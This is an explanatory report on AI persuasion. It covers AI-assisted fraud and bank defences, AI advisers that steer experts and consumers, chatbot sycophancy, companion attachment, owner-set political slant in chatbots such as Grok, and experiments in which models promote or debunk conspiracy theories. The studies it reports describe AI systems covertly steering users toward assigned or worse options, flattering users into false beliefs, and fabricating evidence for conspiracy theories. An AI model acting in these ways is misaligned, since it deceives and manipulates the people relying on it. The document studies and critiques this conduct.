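Email filters are one reason a fraudulent message may not lead to theft. A filter that looks for the same text in thousands of inboxes will do worse when every message is different. But it can also check where a message came from and where its links lead, and better writing doesn't change either. BIFOLD (2026), a Berlin institute involved in the large experiment, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts, and to limit the damage when it does.

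Email filters can't do much about fraud that never passes through email. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) that 1% of cases in which victims were tricked into making a payment started with email, and that these cases made up 7% of the money lost. Two-thirds of cases began elsewhere online, such as on social media and marketplaces.

### Romance and investment scams

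In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts the victim for weeks and then recommends a fake investment. Gressel and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison of AI and humans at the befriending stage. Twenty-two people spent a week exchanging WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was actually an AI agent that made typing errors, paused before replying and went offline at night. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46% did so when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked. Participants also trusted the AI more.

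The difference amounts to about ten people against four, and the comparison wasn't quite fair. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, which some people may have wanted less. The human partners were recruited from a university and given six hours' training; they were not practised criminals working under threat. Participants had to talk to each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI could keep a stranger's interest without that requirement. It is better evidence that an AI can pass as a human friend for a week. When the agent forgot a participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and people accepted that. The experiment used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are now well out of date.

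Criminals already use AI, but mostly to help human workers. All 34 scam insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, typically to translate, polish or draft messages. In one Myanmar operation with about 300 staff, 87% worked on finding victims and winning their trust. None of the insiders described a fully automated scam. They said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than AI, and that senior staff took over to extract the money.

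So in the most damaging kind of conversational fraud, cheap labour has held automation back more than any lack of persuasive skill in AI. This form of containment is grim and probably temporary, because AI prices keep falling and police raids make compounds full of captive workers riskier to run.

Software that screens conversations for scams has trouble with romance scams, because weeks of friendly chat contain nothing obviously wrong. When Gressel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 filter on invented dialogues, it flagged 98% of the tax scams but correctly identified none of the romance scams.

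### Cloned voices and false employees

In the best-known case of video impersonation, in early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. To prevent such fraud, many companies have a call-back rule that requires staff to phone the person who requested an unusual payment, on a number they already had, before making it. The rule works equally well against a forged email, a good mimic and a cloned face, provided people follow it even when the boss seems to be in a hurry.

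Cases like Arup's are rare. In 2025, British banks recorded only 197 cases of CEO fraud, in which a criminal poses as a senior manager, and losses fell by 53% to £5.6 million. But one theft on Arup's scale would have more than quadrupled that total, so a single good year is weak evidence about the risk to any large company.

In a cheaper version aimed at families, a caller uses a relative's cloned voice and claims to be in trouble. Victims told the FBI they lost just over $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025. The true figure could be much higher, because a parent who is fooled may never learn that the voice was cloned.

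Fraudsters also use false identities to get hired. The FBI describes online interviews in which the applicant's lips don't match the voice, or a cough is heard but not seen. Employment scams involving AI cost victims almost $13 million in 2025, but financial losses are a poor measure of the harm because the aim is usually to get access to the employer's computer network. North Korea has reportedly sent thousands of IT workers abroad to get remote jobs under false names, and the FBI identified dozens of victim companies from complaints. Many of these schemes need little AI. In 2025 an American court jailed an Arizona woman who had helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 companies, largely by using stolen identities and keeping the companies' laptops running in her home. Meeting new employees in person would stop most of these schemes, though it would place some burden on firms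 that hire remotely.

### How much of the loss is due to AI?

Nobody knows how much fraud involves AI, because most official figures don't separate it from other fraud. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. Consumers reported $15.9 billion to the Federal Trade Commission, up 27% (Apetrei, 2026, *Experian links AI adoption to rising fraud exposure in latest report*). The two totals overlap, so they can't be added together. British banks recorded £1.28 billion in payment fraud, up 4%. Full-year figures for 2026 aren't out yet.

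All of these leave out people who tell no one. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) describes a man who lost $800,000 of his retirement savings and was too ashamed to tell most of his family. It also gives estimates of more than $500 billion a year for the true total, which depend on assumptions about unreported cases.

The FBI's report gives a rough measure of AI's role. In 2025, 22,364 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of total losses, including $632 million from investment scams. The FBI believes that many victims don't realise AI was involved, so the figure is probably too low. It could also include some cases where AI wasn't the persuader, such as a fake fund that claimed to trade using AI. The 2025 report has no comparable count for earlier years, so we can't identify a trend.

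People who mentioned AI in their complaints lost about $40,000 each on average, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Most of the gap arises because so many of these complaints concern investment scams, which cause large losses even without AI, so the gap alone is weak evidence that AI makes fraud more damaging. Among investment scams, the average loss was about $145,000 with AI and $118,500 overall. Among romance scams, it was about $30,000 with AI and $40,000 overall.

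Fraud was also rising quickly before modern chatbots existed. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 64% in 2021 and 49% in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only at the end of 2022. Losses have since grown by between 21% and 33% a year, although the last two increases are the largest in dollars. Criminals had other advantages over those years, including cryptocurrency, which was involved in more than half of the money lost in 2025. AI has probably added to the growth, but it doesn't explain the whole increase.

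### Checks that work whoever wrote the message

British figures allow a rough test of whether fraud can be contained, because UK Finance divides frauds in which victims make the payment themselves into eight kinds. In the first four rows below, victims mean to pay someone genuine, but a criminal diverts the money. In the last four, the money reaches the person the victim meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster.

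| Kind of scam | Losses in 2021 | Losses in 2024 | Losses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as police or bank staff | £137.3m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Other impersonation | £77.5m | £37.2m | £36.9m |
| False invoices and bank details | £56.7m | £43.1m | £41.3m |
| CEO fraud | £12.7m | £11.9m | £5.6m |
| Goods that never arrive | £64.1m | £98.7m | £118.1m |
| Investment | £171.7m | £158.1m | £221.5m |
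| Romance | £30.9m | £31.8m | £39.2m |
| Advance fees | £32.1m | £35.3m | £58.4m |

Losses to diverted payments halved between 2021 and 2025, even though these scams rely on impersonation, where cloned voices and polished emails should help criminals most. One likely reason is that British banks compare the name a customer types with the name on the receiving account and warn the customer if they differ. Even a convincing imitation of a solicitor can trigger a warning, because the account is not in the solicitor's name. UK Finance also credits its publicity campaigns, though it has an interest in showing that the banks' efforts work and that social media companies should do more.

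The name check is little use against an investment scam, because the account belongs to the company the victim wants to pay. Warnings fail too, since someone who has spent weeks coming to trust an adviser will probably click past them. The first payments are often small and look normal. Some of the 2025 increase comes from frauds that began years earlier and that victims have only now recognised, but UK Finance doesn't think this explains all of it.

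Losses to diverted payments fell by about £145 million between 2021 and 2025, while losses to the other four kinds of fraud rose by about £138 million. The figures don't show whether the same gangs switched methods, but a gang that keeps failing at one fraud has good reason to try another. If they did switch, the checks changed the methods criminals use more than the amount they steal. Keeping the total steady for four years is still an achievement if attempts rose sharply. BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, saw scam attempts rise by 62% in 2025 at nine British institutions, while the number of successful cases across the industry rose by 7%.

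Banks are better at stopping fraud when the criminal, not the customer, makes the payment. In 2025 they stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal this way, and losses fell by 5%. To stop an investment scam, a bank has to overrule its own customer rather than recognise an impostor.

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. The published losses don't show what these delays have achieved. The delays may help most with romance scams, because the average victim makes almost ten payments, so the bank has several chances to step in before most of the money has gone.

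Banks also have to reimburse most victims under rules introduced that same month. The PSR (2026), Britain's payments regulator, reports that victims got back £316 million in the first 18 months, or 88% of the money covered by the rules. This greatly reduces the harm to individuals and gives banks a reason to prevent fraud, but the criminals keep what they stole. The rules don't cover transfers abroad or within the same bank, and Which? (2026), a consumer group, points to sharp increases in both. Losses through international transfers rose by 40% in 2025, to £69.6 million. Which? blames increasingly sophisticated AI scams, but fraudsters would move to unprotected routes even without AI.

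American results are worse, though the categories differ. Losses to government impersonation doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $798 million, and losses to investment fraud rose by 89%, to $8.6 billion. Losses to business email compromise, which resembles the British invoice and CEO frauds, rose by only 3%.

Acting quickly can help recover stolen money while it is still in a bank. In 2025, the FBI asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and saved $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. In one case, a city government in Oregon sent $6 million to a fraudster's account, but the receiving bank had already flagged the account after an earlier theft, and the city's bank recalled the money. These cases are a tiny fraction of the million complaints the FBI received, and a freeze is much harder to arrange once the money is in cryptocurrency.

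The FBI also looks for people who are still sending money to cryptocurrency investment scams and warns them. It contacted 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78% of them hadn't known they were being scammed. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million, equal to about 3% of the losses Americans reported from such scams that year.

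## Can an AI adviser steer the people who rely on it?

Many people trust an AI assistant from the start, whereas a scammer may spend weeks earning that trust. When researchers set up AI advisers to favour one option, the advisers changed a large share of people's choices, and few people noticed. The effect seems strongest when someone has to make a decision and has no firm view yet. Political opinions are probably harder to change this way, but a company that sets an assistant's defaults could still influence a huge number of ordinary decisions.

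### Why advice gets past the attention bottleneck

An assistant doesn't have to win attention, because the user starts the conversation. Someone who asks which pension to choose probably hasn't decided yet. It also matters less if the persuasive effect fades, because a person who signs up for the wrong pension still has it next year, even if they no longer agree with the advice.

McKenna argues in *Sophistry on Steroids?* that persuasion is inherently difficult because people watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart. This defence only works if there are signs to see, and users have little reason to look for them in an assistant that has answered a hundred routine questions correctly.

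### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment at Anthropic. It tested the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, 2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) asked 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) to analyse an advisory service run by a fictional farming cooperative. The specialists worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had to recommend either offering the service to every farm or ending it.

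*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions they faced along the way, each with two defensible options. For example, they could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs, and count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision. Its hidden instructions required it to argue honestly for that option, never falsify data, and back down if the data clearly contradicted its position (Cornelißen, 2026, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*).

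The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

Some analysts had formed a view before the agent gave its own. When the agent disagreed with them, they switched sides 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. This result probably rests on only a couple of dozen decisions, because the agent spoke first in most of the 200 decisions.

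The agent also argued for a randomly chosen final recommendation, but its influence was weaker there. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because by then the analysts were using an estimate of the service's benefits, and the agent had already influenced how they calculated it. The agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. The 82% could be partly luck, because Herdağdelen and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and the four preferences, each set by a coin flip,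 could combine in sixteen ways, which is a lot for 50 people.

Afterwards, most analysts remembered their decisions accurately but explained poorly how they had reached them. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to Cornelißen, none of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent its views, and those who followed it every time were as confident in their recommendation as the others.

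People were bad at recognising what influenced their judgments long before AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents valued houses after seeing asking prices that researchers had altered. The prices influenced the agents as much as they did students, but the students admitted it and the agents mostly denied it.

Following the agent probably did no harm to an individual analyst, because both options were reasonable and the agent argued honestly. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the AI-assisted ones took a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. An analyst who gave up AI to protect their independence would probably make more mistakes.

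The harm comes when many people use the same agent. When nobody assigned it a side, the agent still picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts working alone split evenly on each of the four earlier decisions, 1 in 16 would make any given set of four choices. If they all used an agent with the same preferences and followed each preference 86% of the time, 55% would make the same four choices. A government that commissioned ten such analyses might then mistake one model's preferences for agreement among ten experts. Herdağdelen and colleagues are particularly worried about this happening in AI safety research.

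The 86% figure probably overstates the influence of an ordinary assistant, which has no instructions to argue for one side. It also comes from a single task with invented data, in a field that was new to the participants. Nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. Experience and education didn't reliably protect participants, but a study of 50 people could easily miss a moderate benefit.

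### Advisers with a hidden aim

The agent in that study was honest about everything except why it held its views. A second experiment, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tested advisers that worked against the user. It gave 233 people imaginary decisions, either about purchases, such as a fitness tracker or weight-loss medication, or about personal problems, such as a fight with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three worse ones. The worse purchases included a product that didn't exist and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. For the personal problems, the worse options were avoidance, venting and self-blame.

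Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One adviser tried to help. Another had a hidden objective. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes this objective as an actual score, with 100 points for getting the user to choose a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options, and none for the best one. A third adviser had the same objective plus a set of established psychological tactics.

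In the version published in *PNAS* in September 2026, the hidden objective made shifts towards worse options up to 38 percentage points more common for purchases and 20 for personal problems. The effect on personal problems appeared larger in the early draft, where 42% of choices got worse after people talked to the adviser with the hidden objective, compared with 13% for the helpful adviser.

The tactics added no reliable benefit and made people more suspicious. In the purchase scenarios, 29% of people who talked to the adviser with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the adviser with only the hidden objective and none for the helpful adviser. A company that wanted to steer its customers would therefore do better without the tactics, and its customers would find the steering harder to spot.

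Most people who got bad advice still called the adviser helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 87% said this of the adviser with a hidden objective and 79% of the one that also used tactics, compared with 98% for the helpful adviser. A company that judges its assistant by customer satisfaction could easily miss the difference.

The choices were imaginary, though, and a real shopper would eventually discover that a product didn't exist. Participants also had no money at stake and no reason to check the advice elsewhere. The experiment is good evidence that people can't tell from a conversation whose interests an adviser serves, but it doesn't reliably show how much money they would lose.

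### Why hidden political persuasion did so much worse

In the eight-week experiment, covert persuasion about basic income barely changed people's opinions. This is partly because people's political views are more settled than their views on which statistical method to use. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers deliberately avoided subjects on which most people had made up their minds, and analysts who had already picked a side often changed it.

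The other part of the explanation is that both groups of advisers were helping people with a decision they had to make immediately. The advisers discussed that decision at length, and the researchers recorded the choice straight away, whereas the political chatbot made brief remarks on a subject its users didn't have to decide.

Hidden influence can change people's political opinions while they write about a subject. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of writing assistants that suggest the next few words. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, more than 2,500 people took part, writing about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. Their opinions moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, and they didn't notice. Warning them beforehand or explaining the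 bias afterwards didn't prevent the shift, perhaps because people who accept a suggested sentence have in a sense made the argument themselves.

If this is right, AI advice should matter most when people choose products, medical treatments, suppliers and methods of analysis. In politics, it should matter more for an obscure local ballot question than for a presidential race, because voters know less about the ballot question but still have to answer it.

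### Flattery and false beliefs

An adviser can also do harm by agreeing with people. *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (O'Brien, 2026) reports research which found that chatbots flatter people so readily that their advice can damage relationships and reinforce harmful behaviour. According to PsyPost, the researchers tested eleven models from companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta. One set of questions used 2,000 posts from a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Human readers had unanimously judged each poster to be completely in the wrong. Other questions involved deception or crime, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

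In an early version of this research, from October 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that the models endorsed people's actions about 50% more often than other humans did. They also had volunteers discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace, but they also trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. Developers who train models on users' approval therefore have to correct for this preference to avoid making the models flatter people.

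Anthropic analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025, looking for what it calls disempowerment potential. A conversation has this potential if it could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgments they don't really hold, or acting against their own values. Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in 1 in 6,000. Mild potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each kind.

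Those rates are low, but at 1 in 1,300, every 100 million conversations would include about 77,000 with severe potential for false beliefs. Most of these probably cause no lasting harm. Anthropic had a model classify the conversations and usually couldn't see what people did next. Where it found signs that they had acted, some had ended relationships or sent angry messages because of a false belief. Others regretted sending relatives or love interests messages that Claude had written, including one who told Claude, "I should have listened to my intuition."

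Distorted beliefs usually resulted from flattery, such as Claude responding to speculative theories with words like "CONFIRMED" and "EXACTLY". Users also played an active part by asking Claude what to do or who was right, and they rarely questioned the answer.

Users' ratings also gave little warning. People were more likely than usual to give a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. Ratings fell below average once people had acted against their values, presumably because they could see the damage. But people who had apparently acted on false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably. Unlike someone who regrets sending a message and can learn to stop asking the AI for them, a person who still holds a false belief has no reason to stop.

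Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why, and the cause may be a change in who leaves ratings. It also reports that newer models flatter less. If both trends are real, the use of chatbots for personal problems may be growing faster than developers are reducing flattery.

Flattery from an AI adviser could matter more when the user runs a country. In *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, Yarhi-Milo (2026) worries about AI advisers amplifying leaders' biases and "handing them back their own assumptions with the authority of objective analysis". This is an opinion piece about a risk, not evidence that it has happened. Presidents have always had human flatterers, but a leader who distrusts them might still trust an AI that seems to have no career to protect.

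### Companions

Some people use chatbots more for company than for advice. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025), a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's research, describes the institute's four-week study, in which people who repeatedly used companion chatbots came to want more of the companionship while enjoying it less. Gausen compares this pattern to addiction. Chatbots that made moderate efforts to build a relationship created the strongest attachment, so the most effusive ones may not be the most worrying. Gausen suspects that training AI to satisfy people's short-term preferences makes the problem worse.

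An adviser that gives bad advice normally risks losing its audience. That risk is smaller if people return because they are attached to the adviser, even when they no longer enjoy the conversations. Nobody seems to have tested whether attached users are easier to steer. Anthropic's study suggests they might be, because conversations that showed attachment were more likely to have disempowerment potential, and the potential was more severe when the attachment was stronger. But lonely or distressed people may be more likely both to become attached and to accept bad advice, so the attachment itself may not be the cause.

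### Asking a chatbot how to vote

McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans used AI for election information before the 2026 midterms, and that chatbots recommended candidates and got facts about voting wrong. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users told the Pew Research Center that they search for information with them.

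Wrong facts may be the more immediate problem. A chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline can keep someone from voting without changing their mind. People rarely seem to ask chatbots for voting recommendations, but those who do are probably undecided and may well follow them.

A chatbot might also tell voters what they are likely to want to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model of an AI that advises people with different political preferences and beliefs about the facts. In the model, less-informed people, who most need help, receive less informative and more politically slanted advice. The distortion is mildest when someone's political preferences and beliefs about the facts point the same way, and matters most when they conflict. Someone who favours lower taxes but believes that a particular tax cut will fail is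 therefore at more risk of distorted advice than someone who favours lower taxes and expects the cut to work. This is the opposite of the usual worry about echo chambers, but it is a theoretical prediction that the midterms don't test.

### Who sets the defaults?

McKenna thinks the main danger of AI persuasion is the power of the companies behind it. People discuss moral and political questions using arguments they have picked up from others, a shared stock that McKenna calls the "marketplace of arguments". Building a persuasive AI takes a lot of money and expertise, but a company that has one can cheaply offer the same arguments to everybody. A few powerful organisations could therefore dominate the marketplace, even if all their arguments were sound and their AI was no more persuasive than a person.

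This argument still holds up because its conclusion never depended on how persuasive the models were. McKenna relied on studies of older models that were roughly as persuasive as humans, and newer ones have since become more persuasive than human experts. The Anthropic experiment illustrates the argument on a small scale, as most analysts ended up defending their work with arguments that the agent had supplied.

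The best-documented attempts to change a chatbot's politics come from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes Grok. In February 2025, users found a hidden instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" unprompted, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change. In July, after Musk had complained that Grok was repeating the mainstream media, xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI apologised.

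The New York Times later asked several versions of Grok 41 political questions. By mid-July 2025, xAI's changes had moved more than half of the answers to the right but about a third to the left. So an owner can change a chatbot's politics, though not very precisely. None of these episodes produced evidence of how many users changed their views.

Governments can set defaults too. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek avoids discussing the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. A user who doesn't already know the history would struggle to notice the omission.

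Some defaults favour the AI developer's business, perhaps without anyone having planned it. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a class that used Claude Code to build a panel of AI models from five companies. The models debated a question, then a "chairman" wrote the final answer, and Claude Code always gave that role to Claude. This is only an anecdote, but a coding agent makes thousands of such choices for customers who never look at them.

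### Would rivals, audits or exposure prevent it?

Competition can limit a company's power to steer people, but how much depends on what its rivals do. No company controls all the assistants, so if one slants its answers, others can slant theirs differently or advertise their neutrality, and customers can leave. Suppose that people would split evenly between options A and B without advice, that everyone consults an assistant, and that they choose the option it favours 86% of the time. Suppose also that one company has 60% of the market and its assistant favours A.

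| What the other assistants favour | Share of people who choose A |
|---|---|
| B | 57% |
| Neither option | 72% |
| A | 86% |

Rivals with the opposite bias cancel out most of the effect. A neutral rival protects only its own customers. If all the companies train their models on similar text and the models end up with the same preference, competition doesn't help. The same pattern would hold for political questions, but the shifts would be smaller because people would follow an assistant much less often.

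Customers also have to notice a problem before they can leave. In another Anthropic experiment, reported by The Decoder, AI agents bargained on people's behalf. People represented by Haiku, a weaker model, got worse deals than those represented by the stronger Opus, but the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost the same, at 4.06 for Haiku and 4.05 for Opus. Of 28 people who had used both, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Requiring chatbots to disclose that they're machines wouldn't help here, because the users already know.

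Outsiders are better placed than customers to find a slant in an assistant's advice. An auditor can ask an assistant the same question a thousand times and learn how often it recommends each side, to within about three percentage points. This is far cheaper than measuring a small change in users' opinions. It's also easier than policing secret influence campaigns, because an auditor can question a public assistant just as anyone else can.

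*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions and found low to moderate support, which varied between developers. Egorov and Sonin suggest a subtler test, in which an auditor poses as people with different combinations of political preferences and beliefs. By comparing the answers, the auditor can learn how much the assistant's advice depends on the facts, even though the auditor can't change the facts.

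Tests like these can miss a slant that an owner applies only to certain people, such as long-standing users in one state. Finding such a slant would require access to real conversations. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, run their own studies on about 250,000 conversations with Claude. Anthropic believes this was the first public, independent research on an AI company's usage data. But Anthropic chose to give this access, and a company that was secretly slanting its assistant would be unlikely to do the same.

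Exposure has worked reasonably well against clumsy changes. Grok posts many of its answers publicly on X, so thousands of people saw it go wrong, and after the May 2025 episode xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions. The company still changed them again in July, and published instructions don't show what a model has learned in training. A careful owner who changed the training and affected mostly private conversations would be much harder to catch, although employees could still leak the plan.

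When an agent's default preferences are accidental, there is no plan that someone could leak. For example, nobody told Anthropic's agent to keep picking the same five options. An audit can find a preference like that, but someone still has to decide what to do about it, and replacing it with the opposite preference would be no better. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should give the strongest argument for each option, or ask what the user thinks before offering a view. Either would make the assistant slower and a little more annoying to use, which is a drawback for companies competing on convenience.

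## Does the truth have an advantage when AI argues?

When its instructions allow it to lie, AI can talk people into a false belief about as easily as out of one. The truth does better when the model has to stick to accurate claims, or when listeners already know something about the subject.

The hopeful argument starts from the fact that people aren't especially gullible, and strong arguments move them more than weak ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, so honest persuaders can usually make stronger arguments. When arguments took time and skill to write, a well-funded liar could drown out an honest amateur. AI lets everyone produce arguments with little time or skill, so the quality of the arguments should matter more. If all of this is right, better persuaders will on balance make people's beliefs more accurate.

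The step about evidence is the weak one, because listeners are persuaded by the evidence they hear in the conversation, and a liar can invent as much of that as they like.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provides the best support for the hopeful argument. Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories meet emotional needs, such as a need for control or certainty, so evidence would do little to change believers' minds. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons, then spent about eight minutes talking with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to rebut those reasons.

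Compared with a control group, belief fell by 16.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale in the first experiment and 12.3 points in the second. In the first, 27% of the people who had argued with the AI finished below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect had not measurably shrunk two months later, but most of a chatbot's effect on policy opinions fades within a month. One possible reason for the difference is that people keep hearing both sides of a policy debate, while a believer who loses their main piece of evidence may not find another.

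In 2026 *Science* attached a warning to the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had put stray rows in the public data. The corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, appeared in September. Its main analyses include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20% and stays down for two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The finding appears to hold, although the point estimates above come from the original analysis.

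Other experiments extended this finding. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, reduced belief in election fraud among 1,802 Republicans. The firmest believers moved most, perhaps partly because their belief had the most room to drop. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, got a similar result with one of the oldest kinds of conspiracy theory. *Just the facts* (2025) tested eight versions of the conversation, and most worked. Bittel reports in *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* that Costello sees "cause for optimism" about people's willingness to update their beliefs when shown good arguments.

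That optimism may be justified, but these experiments can't show that truth has an advantage, because the AI always argued against the conspiracy theory. A fair test also needs the same AI to argue for it.

### Talking people into them

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that ran that test with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the AI's instructions allowed it to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the chosen theories false and 2% true.

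| Model | Change in belief when the AI argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) | Share of its supporting claims rated false when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
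| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two rows, the gap between promoting and debunking is small enough to be due to chance. Claude was more persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories and Gemini when debunking them, so neither side had a consistent advantage. Removing the safeguards made little difference, since ordinary GPT-4o argued for the conspiracy in 97% of the conversations in which it was told to. The experiments had no control group without a persuasive conversation, but earlier work with the same method found that belief barely changes in such a group.

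People also liked the misleading AI better. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, against 3.8 for the debunking AI, and found it more informative and less adversarial. Their trust in AI also rose more. This is probably because the misleading AI supported something they half believed, while the debunking AI challenged it. Customer ratings would therefore not protect against an AI that spreads falsehoods.

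Truth did have one advantage that doesn't show up in the averages. In the first experiment, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Lies made many people somewhat more open to a conspiracy theory, while facts led a smaller number to more or less abandon one.

People who trusted AI more changed their opinions more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views and age made no reliable difference. The result for frequent users is mildly encouraging, though it could reflect the kind of person who uses AI a lot rather than anything they learn by using it.

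### Corrections work, in good conditions

One participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the claim 49 out of 100. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the rating rose to 99. A second conversation rebutted the false claims, and the rating dropped to 10.

That case is extreme, but the averages moved in the same direction. In the first experiment, correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. Costello and colleagues reasonably conclude that people can recover from this kind of deception.

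But the correction came immediately, and people first read that the AI might have lied to them. The correcting AI also had the whole earlier conversation, including the persuader's secret instructions. Outside an experiment, someone misled in a private chat usually doesn't know it, and no fact-checker has the transcript. The experiments show that the false beliefs can be corrected, but not that anyone would correct them in practice.

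### Telling the AI to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to always use accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it was on. This made it about two-thirds less effective than ordinary GPT-4o at promoting conspiracy theories, but it remained about as effective at debunking them.

Part of the reduction came from the model failing to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it went through the facts, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, the model did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of its previous effect. By a rough calculation, these weaker arguments explain a little over half of the total reduction.

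The experiments' closest test of whether the truth has an advantage is a comparison in which both sides had to use facts and the model was willing to argue either one. Debunking was about three points stronger than promotion. This suggests a modest advantage for the truth, but the result was only just statistically significant and came from an analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance.

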